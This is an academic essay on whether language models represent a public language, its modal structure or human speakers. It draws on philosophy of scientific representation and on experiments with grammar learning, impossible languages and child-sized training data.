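The construction of language models does draw on some linguistics. In *Distributional Semantics*, Lenci and Sahlgren call the distributional hypothesis the theoretical foundation of the study of meaning through context. But the hypothesis is a thin theory, with no account of subjects, verbs or clauses.

Linguists' judgements also enter through testing. GLUE, a set of tests from 2018, checks whether a network can recognise acceptable sentences, paraphrases and contradictions, and work out what a pronoun refers to. Grindrod describes how such tests affected BERT, an early transformer trained both to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence had followed another. Other engineers found that the second task worsened results on them, so they dropped it and called the new version RoBERTa. Grindrod thinks such feedback gives linguistic notions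 an indirect influence on the finished network. That influence has probably weakened as post-training has come to cover much besides language.

The other outside elements, such as the optimisation method, the limits of the hardware and the engineers' budget, have nothing to do with language. They make a network independent of linguistic theory, as a toy horse made Frisch's model independent of economics. But Frisch chose his analogy to understand the business cycle, whereas hardware limits and budgets do not help anyone understand language. A mixture of ingredients is therefore not enough to connect a model with a theory.

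The connection can come later, through use. Ladyman and Nefdt cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, which shows that people measured temperature precisely decades before they had a successful theory of it. They could do so because they had ways of checking their instruments without one. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another and distrusted the type if their readings differed. Linguists can do the same with networks. If several networks trained on different samples of English give the same result for a construction, that result is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one corpus. The networks may still share a bias, however, as they would if every sample came from the web.

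Linguistic theory can also supply questions for researchers to test on language models. Generative grammarians hold that in "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?", "who" has moved from a position after "met" and left a gap there. The theory implies that filling the gap, as in "Who did Linda say Vinesh met Poppy?", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Ladyman and Nefdt report a 2018 experiment in which Wilcox and colleagues found that recurrent networks gave lower probabilities to words that wrongly filled such gaps, although no engineer had given the networks explicit information about gaps.

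Here the lack of built-in theory is an advantage. If a linguist had written the rule about gaps into a parser, finding that the parser obeyed it would be no evidence for the rule. When a network shows the same pattern after learning only from text, this shows that the text contains enough information to recover the pattern, which many linguists had doubted. It does not show that the network uses the grammarians' explanation, since the network might make the same predictions in another way.

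Today's large networks are less independent of theory than the small ones of 2018, because their corpora can include linguistics textbooks and papers, with example sentences and linguists' judgements of their grammaticality. A network that rejects a famous ungrammatical sentence may only be repeating what a linguist wrote about it, so researchers need to test it on unpublished sentences.

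## What, if anything, does a language model represent?

A linguist who tests a theory of grammar on a language model hopes to learn about English or its speakers, not just about the model. Whether the results carry over depends on what the model represents. Philosophers of science disagree about what determines a scientific model's target, and their answers imply different targets for language models.

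### Three ways to fix a target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists conditions that an account of representation should meet. People must be able to draw conclusions about the target by working with the model. An inaccurate model must still count as a model of its target, as J. J. Thomson's model of the atom does. Representation also runs in one direction. For example, a photograph of cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph.

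Ruyant sorts the existing accounts by whether they appeal to resemblance, to users' intentions or to norms. If resemblance fixes the target, a map represents Lisbon because its lines are arranged like Lisbon's streets. This explains how we can learn about the city from the map. But the city resembles the map too, and it doesn't represent the map. Resemblance also makes misrepresentation hard to understand, because a map with half the streets in the wrong place would still be a map of Lisbon, though a bad one, although it would no longer look much like the city. Mauricio Suárez argued in *Scientific representation* (2003) that similarity is a common means of representation but not what representation consists in.

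Perhaps the user's intention fixes the target instead. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody at the table says that it does. This view allows a representation to be inaccurate, but we can't learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. We could let the pepper mill stand for Mozambique and put the salt to its right to show that Madagascar lies to the east, but then we would be relying on the arrangement as well as the stipulation. The view also makes misuse impossible. If intention fixes the target, a tourist who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is holding a very poor map of Brussels, but most of us would say that she is misusing a map of Lisbon.

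Ruyant prefers to explain representation by norms. The map represents Lisbon because people consider it appropriate for finding one's way around the city, however bad it is and whatever the tourist does with it. But a norm alone puts little constraint on what can represent what. Astrologers have settled rules for reading a person's future from the planets, but these don't make the planets informative. In *Two senses of representation in science*, Ruyant (2024) admits that his theory does not say what makes a use appropriate. He suggests that scientists look for robustness, explanatory power and agreement with accepted theories.

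The 2024 paper also gives intention a role. In one sense, a map represents whatever a person uses it to form beliefs about, as long as she accepts it as reliable. In another, it represents what a community considers it appropriate for. The tourist's map therefore represents Brussels to her and Lisbon to the community, just as someone may say "moth" and mean a butterfly. The second sense depends on the community, so linguists and a software company's customers could have different norms for the same network.

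### A public language

Grindrod proposes that a language model represents a public language such as English, not any speaker's linguistic competence. Noam Chomsky considers public languages unfit for scientific study, partly because their boundaries are arbitrary. Some German dialects are very close to dialects we call Dutch, and their speakers cannot understand speakers of certain other German dialects. Grindrod replies that an economist who studies wages in the north of England also has to decide where the north ends. Chomsky also objects that public languages explain nothing that a theory of individual speakers would not. Grindrod, following Carlos Santana, answers that this is true only if we don't count facts about communication and language change as linguistic.

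For Grindrod, a public language consists of conventions, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed as regularities that people adopt to coordinate with one another. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone else drives on the same side. Similarly, "dog" is a useful word for dogs only because other English speakers use it that way. Philosophers dispute the details, but Grindrod needs only three claims: conventions belong to groups, they show up in what people say and write, and they cover grammar and meaning as well as sound. A corpus, which records many people's usage, is then the right kind of evidence about a public language.

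*Language Models Model Language* (2025) adopts the linguist Mańczak's simpler view that a language is the totality of its texts, with frequency as its organising principle. On this view, a model of the texts is already a model of the language. The paper treats the success of language models as strong support for Mańczak. But a network trained on sea levels might predict the tides very well without showing that tides are nothing but a series of measurements. Frequency also doesn't show whether a common usage is a mistake. Many people write "could of" for "could have", and a linguist interested in conventions will want to know whether those people would correct it if somebody pointed it out.

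To use a network as a model of English, a linguist has to say which parts of it stand for what. Grindrod takes over Michael Weisberg's term for such a statement, a construal. Models need one because the same structure can have quite different targets, as the Lotka–Volterra equations show:

x′ = ax − bxy
y′ = −cy + dxy

If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the prey multiply unless predators eat them, and the predators die out unless they find prey. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used the same equations with x as the employment rate and y as the workers' share of national income. When employment is high, workers can push up wages, which reduces profits and eventually hiring. The equations alone do not determine whether x and y represent animal populations or employment and the workers' share of income.

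Weisberg's construal has four parts. The assignment says which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target, and the scope says which aspects of the target the model covers. The dynamical fidelity criteria say how close the model's output has to come to the target's behaviour. The representational fidelity criteria say how far the model must produce that output in the same way as the target does. Grindrod's example is syntactic dependency, the relation between words such as a verb and its subject. Here is how one might fill in a construal for agreement in number, with invented figures for the accuracy required:

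| Part of the construal | Predators and prey | Agreement in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | x stands for prey, y for predators | A pattern of activity in the network stands for the relation between a verb and its subject |
| Scope | The sizes of two populations, but not the animals' ages or locations | Singular and plural verbs in written English, but not pronunciation |
| Dynamical fidelity | Predicted populations within 20% of the real ones | The correct verb form gets the higher probability in 95% of test sentences |
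| Representational fidelity | Predators increase because they eat prey | The choice of verb form depends on the subject and not on the nearest noun |

A linguist can check dynamical fidelity from the network's output, but must look inside the network to check the assignment and the representational fidelity. For this, Grindrod relies on research with probes, which has recovered syntactic relations from networks' vectors. He expects such relations to be spread over many parts of a network.

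This reverses the usual order of work. Volterra knew that x stood for prey before he solved any equations, whereas a linguist has to train a network first and then search it for something that could stand for the subject of a verb. Grindrod accepts this and regards the construal as a long exploratory project. Linguists can refine it by comparing networks. If several networks differ in structure but handle agreement equally well, and apparently in the same way, linguists can ignore that difference in the construal. Until someone has completed the assignment, the network is only a candidate for the kind of model that Grindrod wants.

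Ryan Nefdt suggested in 2023 that neural networks have remarkable dynamical fidelity but lack representational fidelity. One could then treat a network's output as representing what people write, without taking its internal structure to represent anything. Grindrod allows that this is possible but finds it unambitious, because such a model would predict usage without helping to explain it.

### Modal structure

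Ladyman and Nefdt think language models can capture the modal structure of language, the pattern of what is possible, probable or necessary in it. This target does not require the network's parts to match anything. Perhaps nobody has ever written "The badger returned the keys on Thursday" or "Badger the on returned keys Thursday the". A list of every sentence ever written would then omit both, but an English speaker could easily write the first and would write the second only as an example of nonsense. That difference is part of the modal structure of English.

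Modal structure includes statistical regularities, laws, causes and mechanisms, and a model may capture some of these without the others. Ladyman and Nefdt explain this with the history of astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger one, the deferent. If u(θ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction θ, a simple version puts the planet at

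z(t) = R·u(αt) + r·u(βt)

as seen from the earth, where R and r are the sizes of the circles and α and β are the speeds of rotation. With suitable numbers, this tells an astronomer roughly where to look for the planet on future nights. For Ladyman and Nefdt, a model that supports such predictions already represents some modal structure.

If we double both radii, R and r, the planet is twice as far away at every moment but its direction doesn't change. So we can work out the ratio of the radii from records of direction (about 0.72 for Venus), but not their lengths. Two models can therefore predict the same positions in the sky for Venus but different phases. Ptolemy placed the whole epicycle of Venus between the earth and the sun, where we could never see the planet fully lit. In Kepler's system Venus goes around the sun and passes behind it, so it must show a full set of phases, like the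 moon. Galileo saw such phases through a telescope in 1610.

Newton's model includes gravity as a cause and implies that Mercury's orbit is not exactly an ellipse, but it does not explain how gravity crosses empty space. It also represents the sun as at rest in absolute space, which physicists can treat as surplus structure, a part of the model that stands for nothing. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that representing modal structure is a matter of degree, and place language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models".

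In 2023, Kodner and colleagues used the same comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy to dismiss language models, arguing that they predict accurately without explaining anything (reported in Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026, *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*). Ladyman and Nefdt can accept most of this, since they hold that a model may succeed without representing causes. Their difficulty is that accurate predictions alone are not enough to establish how much modal structure a model has captured. They concede that predictive success doesn't imply that a model represents this structure accurately, but say realists take persistent success as a sign that it does.

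Accurate prediction can be a weak sign that a model has recovered the laws behind what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict orbits accurately. If it had recovered Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations would have depended on the quantities in his laws, such as a planet's position and velocity. The researchers found little such dependence.

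In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the outcome depended on how many past positions the network could take in. With a long context it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and a Newtonian model appeared only when the researchers cut the context to two positions. Two are enough for Newton's method. If we measure time in steps and a(x) is the acceleration that gravity causes at position x, then

x(t+1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t−1) + a(x(t))

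The last two positions give the planet's velocity, and the law of gravity determines the rest. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse, even if we know where the sun is, so the network could not rely on geometry. The paper describes prediction as "necessary but not sufficient" for having a model of the world.

Prediction is a better test when researchers choose cases for which rival models give different predictions, as with the phases of Venus. Ladyman and Nefdt cite a good linguistic example from 2016, in which Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, but that figure alone means little, because copying the number of the nearest noun usually gives the right answer too. The researchers therefore also tried sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "The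 keys to the cabinet are". Copying the nearest noun would fail on these, but the network was right 82% of the time with as many as four such nouns. However, it had been trained specifically for this task, so the result does not show what a network learns from predicting text in general.

Ladyman and Nefdt add evidence about meaning and conversation. In one test, networks had to translate artificial commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP) and then do the same with new combinations. Early results were mixed, but transformers have since done much better. Language models also do well on tests that require working out what a character in a story falsely believes, an ability that may help people understand hints and sarcasm. The evidence from these tests is the weakest part of the case, because the tests may have been in the training data.

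Ladyman and Nefdt, relying on the example of the thermometer, also decline to say what language is. This is a problem because possibility in language can mean several things. By the usual rules of English grammar, "The key the guest the porter knew lost turned up" is a correct sentence, although hardly anyone would write it or follow it at first reading. A network that gives it a very low probability is accurate about what people write but misleading about what the grammar allows. We can't tell whether the low probability is a success or a failure until we have chosen which of these the network is meant to represent.

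### "Planet" as the name of a word

Ruyant starts from how people ordinarily use language models rather than how a linguist could use them. He accepts that parts of the networks probably resemble the structure of a language, but users rely on far more than that. A chatbot can list the planets, mention that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as one in 2006 and give a mnemonic for the rest. None of this belongs to the meaning of "planet", so for Ruyant the resemblance to a language does not establish what the whole network represents.

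Suppose a user types "Venus is a" and a language model continues with "planet". The output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant argues that it stands for the word. On this view, a language model represents texts, which may in turn represent planets, much as a photograph of a street map is a picture of the map and not of the streets.

Ruyant's first argument is that tokens in general stand for words and pieces of words. When a model represents something through its parts, those parts stand for parts of the target. The tokens "und", "es" and "ired" can stand for pieces of the word "undesired", but an undesired guest has no part for "und" to stand for. If tokens stood for things in the world, fragments like these would stand for nothing, even though the network needs them to work.

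Ruyant's argument does not rule out that a sequence of tokens may stand for something in the world, even if many single tokens don't. The letter L stands for no part of Lisbon, but "Lisbon" still names the city. Ruyant also argues that since a program trained on molecular data represents molecules, one trained on texts should represent something linguistic. But the kind of data does not determine the target by itself. Doctors use programs trained on X-ray images to find out about bones and lungs, not about images.

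Ruyant's argument from post-training is better. A language model assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. If "could" meant what people are likely to write, post-training would usually make the model worse, yet its makers consider the result an improvement. Ruyant infers that "could" is normative, so the model represents what may come next in the kind of text its makers consider appropriate. They began to define this kind of text when they filtered the training text by its similarity to Wikipedia, and they narrow it much further in post-training. Which texts qualify depends on the makers' practical and moral aims as well as on English.

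Ruyant considers the reply that post-training is only an idealisation, which distorts the model a little to make it easier to use, and thinks this reply may work for those who hold that intentions determine a model's target. But the comparison with physics is strained. A physicist who ignores friction would generally be happy to include it if the calculation were no harder, whereas a company would not want its assistant to write more like the average internet forum, even if that took no extra effort.

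The account is less secure on who sets the norms. Ruyant says that taking a chatbot's output as directly representing the world is misuse, like navigating Brussels with a map of Lisbon, and that vendors may encourage it. But he also says that the makers set the norms. If a company trains its assistant to give correct answers about planets and sells it for that purpose, then using it to learn about planets is appropriate by the makers' norms. Ruyant points out that the makers call these programs language models, not models of the world, but the name is weaker evidence of their norms than what they train and sell the programs to do.

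Ruyant calls a conversation with a chatbot a fiction, in which the user imagines an exchange with a helpful assistant. He reasons that nobody has normally written the text a chatbot produces, so the user is representing an imaginary text with it. The imaginary text can become real, for instance when the user sends an email that the chatbot drafted. Ruyant compares this with an engineer who uses a model to imagine a bridge that a company later builds.

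### Do models have to represent anything?

These proposals all assume that a language model has a target. Artefactualists such as Tarja Knuuttila, who treat models mainly as tools, object that many useful models have no target. They also doubt that representation explains how people learn from models that do have one. In a paper accepted in February 2026, Sartori replies using Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account, named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation.

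A strip of litmus paper dipped in vinegar illustrates denotation, exemplification, keying and imputation. The strip denotes the vinegar, meaning that its user takes it to be about the vinegar. It exemplifies redness because it is red and the user looks at its redness. A key translates red into acidic, and the user then imputes acidity to the vinegar. The representation is accurate if the vinegar is acidic. Acidity does not look like anything, so accuracy here does not depend on resemblance.

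We can describe a linguist's use of a network in the same way. The network gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The linguist's key translates the higher probability into a convention of English, and she imputes that convention to the language. A key that translated every low probability into a grammatical error would work badly, since it would misclassify the sentence about the porter as ungrammatical. Sartori accepts that the model alone cannot justify such conclusions. The linguist has to check them against other models, theories and observations.

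Sartori concedes that some models have no target. To be a model, he says, an object needs only an interpretation under which it exemplifies certain properties. The blueprint of an unbuilt bridge is a model that denotes nothing yet. An assistant that drafts a letter also seems to be a model without a target, which fits Ruyant's comparison with engineering.

Critics have argued in two ways that representation explains nothing. Knuuttila argued in 2011 that if users' purposes make something a representation, we gain little by saying that a model gives us knowledge because it represents. Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira adds that a model can misrepresent its target, so representing it cannot be why the model succeeds. Sartori agrees that representation does not guarantee success. Accuracy also matters, and it does not depend on anyone's purposes. Someone can decide that a pencil is a model of the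 universe, but it will be a bad model whatever they intend. This answers Sanches de Oliveira fairly well. Knuuttila can still ask why one model led to accurate conclusions and another did not. Answering that means looking at how people built and used each model, which Sartori's scheme helps to organise but cannot replace.

Suzuki and Sugawara defend the use of language models without assuming that they resemble speakers. They treat language models as minimal models, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff's term for models that need not resemble anything real. His example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate districts, even though the rule allowed a counter to stay put when most of its neighbours were of the other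 kind. This gives us a reason to doubt that segregation requires strong prejudice, although it does not show how any real city became segregated.

A language model can likewise be used to challenge claims of impossibility. If linguists hold that nobody could learn a certain pattern without some built-in rule, and a network without the rule learns it, that result counts against the claim. Suzuki and Sugawara call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real mechanism. They add that experts must find the model's scenario credible, so a network can fail to provide even a how-possibly explanation.

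It is debatable whether such a model lacks a target. Knuuttila discusses a 1970 model with which the economist James Tobin showed that the pattern monetarists had found in money and inflation could also arise from Keynesian assumptions. She thinks the model has no actual economy as its target and shows only what is possible. Sartori replies that such a possibility is a possibility for real economies. To represent it, the model needs only a key that translates "this happens in the model" into "this could happen in the economy". The same key would turn a minimal language model into a representation of how people could learn a language. Knuuttila and Sartori agree about what we may infer from Tobin's model, so this part of their dispute is largely about the word "represent".

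### Where the proposals conflict

Grindrod and Ruyant mostly discuss different uses of language models, so they disagree less than they seem to. Grindrod asks whether linguists could use an idealised network, without commercial post-training, as a model of English. Ruyant asks what companies' products represent in everyday use, though he allows that people might also use them to learn about the structure of languages. By his 2024 definition, that use is appropriate once the community of linguists accepts it. A base model could therefore represent English when linguists use it, while its post-trained version represents approved answers when the company's customers use it. Ruyant's claim that "planet" stands for a word is also compatible with Grindrod's view, since a model of English should be about words.

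Grindrod disagrees more seriously with Ladyman and Nefdt. A network might always choose the right verb form, but through a tangle of special cases in which nothing corresponds to the subject of a sentence. Ladyman and Nefdt could say that this network captures the modal structure of agreement, because it is right about which sentences are possible. By Grindrod's standard, it fails as a model of the convention, because no part of it stands for the relation between verb and subject. A linguist could still use it to predict which sentences people accept, but to find out why people accept them, the linguist would have to look for another network or go back to studying English directly.

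The proposals also conflict over post-training. Ladyman and Nefdt count human feedback in favour of language models, whereas Ruyant holds that it replaces the language with a class of texts that somebody has designed. For example, English speakers swear a good deal, but companies train their assistants not to. This makes an assistant a less accurate model of English, though a more accurate model of approved texts.

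## Can a language model stand in for a human speaker or learner?

Even an accurate model of English as a public language may reveal little about the people who speak it, just as a good map of the bus routes reveals little about how the drivers remember them. Many linguists regard their subject as a branch of psychology. They want to know what speakers have in their heads and how children acquire it, so a language model can help them only if it resembles a speaker or a learner in some relevant way.

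### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished linguistic competence, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on particular occasions. Performance also depends on memory, attention and manners. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb form still knows how agreement works. Generative linguists want a theory of competence and treat performance as evidence for it.

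In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, Dupre (2021) argues that the distinction between competence and performance makes neural networks unlikely to reveal competence, but he considers how they might. Linguists disagree about pairs such as "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly". The sentences look alike, but we can say "It seems Mikhail reads regularly" and not "It wants Mikhail reads regularly". Traditionally, linguists held that speakers build the two by different operations, but some now think that one operation produces both. A researcher might train a network on ordinary text, examine whether it processes the two sentences in the same way internally, and take the result as evidence about speakers.

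That would be reasonable if performance were just competence plus noise, such as mumbling and false starts, because a network trained on enough text can average out the noise. Dupre thinks performance differs from competence much more than that. Speakers may learn some ordinary types of sentence as exceptions to their grammar. His examples include echo questions ("Alejandro said what?") and dropped subjects ("Saw Marcel at the shops earlier"). A grammar that generated these would be more complicated, which would make it harder to explain how children learn it and how it evolved, so a linguist may have good reason to leave them out. But people use such sentences regularly, and nothing in next-token training distinguishes them from the sentences the grammar generates.

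Sentences can also have structure that speakers don't pronounce. In "The team that the millionaire bought lost", the team is both what lost and what the millionaire bought. Many generative linguists therefore hold that the speaker's internal structure contains "the team" twice, although the speaker pronounces it once. A network can predict the text without anything that corresponds to the silent copy. Linguists argue for such structures partly with evidence from other languages, child development and neuroscience, which a network trained only on text does not have.

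Dupre concludes that networks are unlikely to reveal competence, but only to the extent that mainstream generative grammar is right about the gap between competence and performance. He concedes that once linguists have described competence, networks may help to test how much of it a child could learn from experience.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, replies that the condition is highly controversial. Several schools of linguistics keep grammar close to the sentences people produce, and they could treat an echo question as part of what a speaker knows. He adds that linguists defend a wide gap between grammar and usage partly because they believe nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone. If networks do learn one from examples, that belief loses support, and so does the gap. This is a fair point against one argument for the gap, but it doesn't affect the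 arguments linguists draw from comparing languages.

A network's output needs interpreting too. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, 64 times lower, because the words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in grammar, as linguists do with human subjects. On one such test of agreement, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People get 85% right on the same task.

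A 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, which Futrell and Mahowald also describe, bears more directly on Dupre's argument. The researchers trained networks on English-like text in which the verb always stood next to its subject. Such text fits the rule that the verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun equally well. When the researchers tried "The key to the cabinets", the networks preferred "is" to "are", as people do. So a network trained on performance can learn the rule that linguists attribute to speakers even when the text fits another rule equally well. It is much less clear whether the same could happen with silent copies, since no choice between "is" and "are" would reveal them.

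### Model systems

Futrell and Mahowald call language models "model systems" for the study of language. They expect to learn from the models about how people process language but, unlike Piantadosi, do not think the models can replace linguistic theories.

Futrell and Mahowald take their main precedent from vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. Decades later, engineers with no interest in brains trained convolutional networks to classify photographs. The early layers developed edge detectors, and later layers resembled later stages of processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald explain the resemblance with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, that a harder problem has fewer solutions. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, so two sorting programs may have little in common.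 Using language is harder, because a system has to store words, handle new sentences and work fast all at once, so brains and networks that manage it should share some of their solution.

Resnik (2026) objects in *Are language models models?* that a model must contain parts and relations that correspond to those of its target. He goes through the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing system: what it computes, by what procedure, and in what hardware. A pocket calculator, for instance, computes sums by a digit-carrying procedure that runs on transistors.

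Resnik sees no case for language models at the level of hardware, and Futrell and Mahowald do not claim one. He rejects the argument from convergence at the level of procedure, since the same task can be done in different ways. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Two programs can compute the same Fibonacci numbers, one by working upwards from the start of the series and the other by repeatedly calling itself. Resnik also thinks language is unlike object recognition because it breaks down into very distinct subproblems. He points out that medical researchers choose their model animals based on known mechanisms. They study tumours in mice, which share the relevant genetic pathways with us, and influenza in ferrets, whose lungs work like ours.

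Resnik grants that networks may approximate many linguistic phenomena at the level of what is computed. But he distrusts a uniform account of language, because evolution modifies existing parts instead of producing elegant systems. Researchers would still have to connect such an account to real-time processes in specialised parts of the brain. He is happy for linguists to use language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is.

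Resnik asks us to imagine two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why we would expect to find human mechanisms inside them. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that it would be negligent not to look. If dolphin scientists studied hunting, they would learn a lot from a shark, because they would have to ask which parts of their own method are necessary for hunting.

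They are right that the shark would be useful, but as a contrast, and a mouse with a tumour is supposed to be more than that. Futrell (2026) comes close to accepting this in lecture slides, describing language models as "comparative systems" that share some properties with humans but not others, and not as proxies for models of human cognition. R. I. G. Hughes distinguishes between a representation and a representative. A mouse can be a representative of mammals because of common descent, and physicists have measured exponents that put the Ising model in the same class as real magnets. The contravariance principle gives linguists a reason to expect that networks and speakers belong together in some respects, but only experiments can show which.

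### How possibly and how actually

Different kinds of explanation require different experimental evidence. A how-possibly explanation needs only one credible counterexample to a claim that something is impossible. The main such claim here is generative linguists' argument that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without strong innate biases. To challenge it, a network without such biases must learn the grammar from comparable evidence. Millière notes that a network's failure is harder to interpret, because people may be able to learn what that particular network cannot.

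Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements for a how-actually explanation from Cao and Yamins. First, the model must take in the same kind of input as humans, perform the relevant task and predict human behaviour, including mistakes. Second, researchers must be able to translate the model's internal activity into brain activity using only the sorts of transformation that would match one person's brain to another's, such as a linear one. Without this restriction, the second requirement would be too easy to meet, since a sufficiently flexible translation can match almost anything to anything.

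Suzuki and Sugawara think convolutional networks for vision meet both requirements. These networks take in photographs and make errors like those of primates, and their early, middle and late layers best predict activity in the corresponding areas of the visual system. Language models do not yet meet either requirement. Suzuki and Sugawara treat the difference as one of degree, so an experiment with more childlike training moves a model some way towards explaining how people actually learn.

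### Learning impossible languages

No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words, such as putting the negative in fourth place. Linguists call a language "impossible" if it breaks a universal principle like this one. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT were "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If they are right, a network's success with English can't help explain why human languages are the way they are.

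Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by altering English text. They rearranged the words in one version by a fixed pattern that depended only on sentence length, and shuffled them at random in another. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on each version and measured its perplexity. According to Millière's summary, the model did best on ordinary English and worst on the random shuffles, with the fixed shuffles in between. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the network has biases that favour human languages.

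Later studies have complicated this result. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) applied the method to nine languages, with 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Ease of learning also varied much more between languages than between a language and its impossible versions. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also found that ease of learning did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones, although it usually distinguished a language from altered versions of itself.

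*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) concludes that learning even some impossible languages disqualifies language models as models of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people may not pass this test either. In a 2003 experiment, participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. But the participants already spoke a language, so they were not learning as infants do. Raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, so nobody has the human measurements needed for a comparison with the networks.

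Two studies from 2026 help to explain the mixed results. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, investigated locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to stand close together. They invented languages of six symbols in which the nearest k symbols give no information about the next one:

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

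Here W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing Cₙ reduces uncertainty about W. To make such a language with k = 1, the researchers interleaved two independent sequences, so that each symbol depended on symbols at least two places back. For k = 8 they interleaved nine. In the control languages they placed the same sequences one after another.

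GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on every language, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and the delay generally grew with k. How fast a network learns a language is therefore a separate question from whether it can learn it, and speed probably matters more for comparisons with children, who have only a few years to learn. DeBERTa, a network that learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, showed no such delay. McInnerney and colleagues suggest the delay may come from predicting in one direction. People also hear speech in order, so networks and speakers might share this bias.

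The other study looked at size. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a network's perplexity was on altered English than on matching ordinary English:

| Change to the text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
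| Marker moved four words from the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large networks can master impossible languages as long as there is a rule for recovering the meaning, which random shuffling destroys. They consider this closer to Chomsky's position than to Kallini's. But the table exaggerates the effect of size because it compares different families of network. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from half a billion to seven billion weights and fell only at fourteen billion.

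The large networks had also learned ordinary English before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text. A person who reads English well can learn to read it in a mirror, but that doesn't show that mirror writing would be easy to learn as a first script. A fair comparison with Kallini's experiment would require training a large network on an impossible language from the start.

### Training on a child's share of language

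Suzuki and Sugawara cite an estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Large language models train on thousands of times as many, or more. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, therefore limits entrants to 100 million words of training data. In the first round, the best entries matched Llama 2 on some tests of grammar and understanding, although Llama 2 had trained on two trillion tokens.

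This is good evidence that a text of that size contains enough information for a model to learn a great deal of grammar. But many of the best entries went through the text hundreds or thousands of times. A model that makes five hundred passes through 100 million words processes 50 billion words, whereas a child usually hears a sentence once. Suzuki and Sugawara also report that methods inspired by human learning, such as adding pictures to the text, did not always help. In 2026 they still had reservations about how closely such training resembles a child's.

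Two smaller experiments from 2023 are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of what one child heard in its first two years. The networks learned to tell nouns from verbs but did poorly on subject-verb agreement. Yedetore and colleagues got a negative result for yes/no questions.

Linguists disagree about what is missing. Futrell and Mahowald report that building phrase structure into networks makes them learn somewhat more efficiently but leaves most of the gap, which they expect better general learning methods to close. In a commentary on their article, McCoy (2026) describes another way to build linguistic theory into a network. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that obeyed a generative theory of syllables. It could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It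 could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data. The result shows that a bias towards the right structures can greatly reduce the evidence a learner needs, but it does not show that children are born with such a bias.

Networks that needed less data might still not learn as children do. In *Beyond the data gap*, McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2026) describe deaf children without access to a sign language who invent gesture systems with more structure than their families' gestures. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, pupils created a sign language, and each new cohort added grammar that the previous one had not used. It is not obvious why a network trained to reproduce the statistics of its input would add structure that the input lacks.

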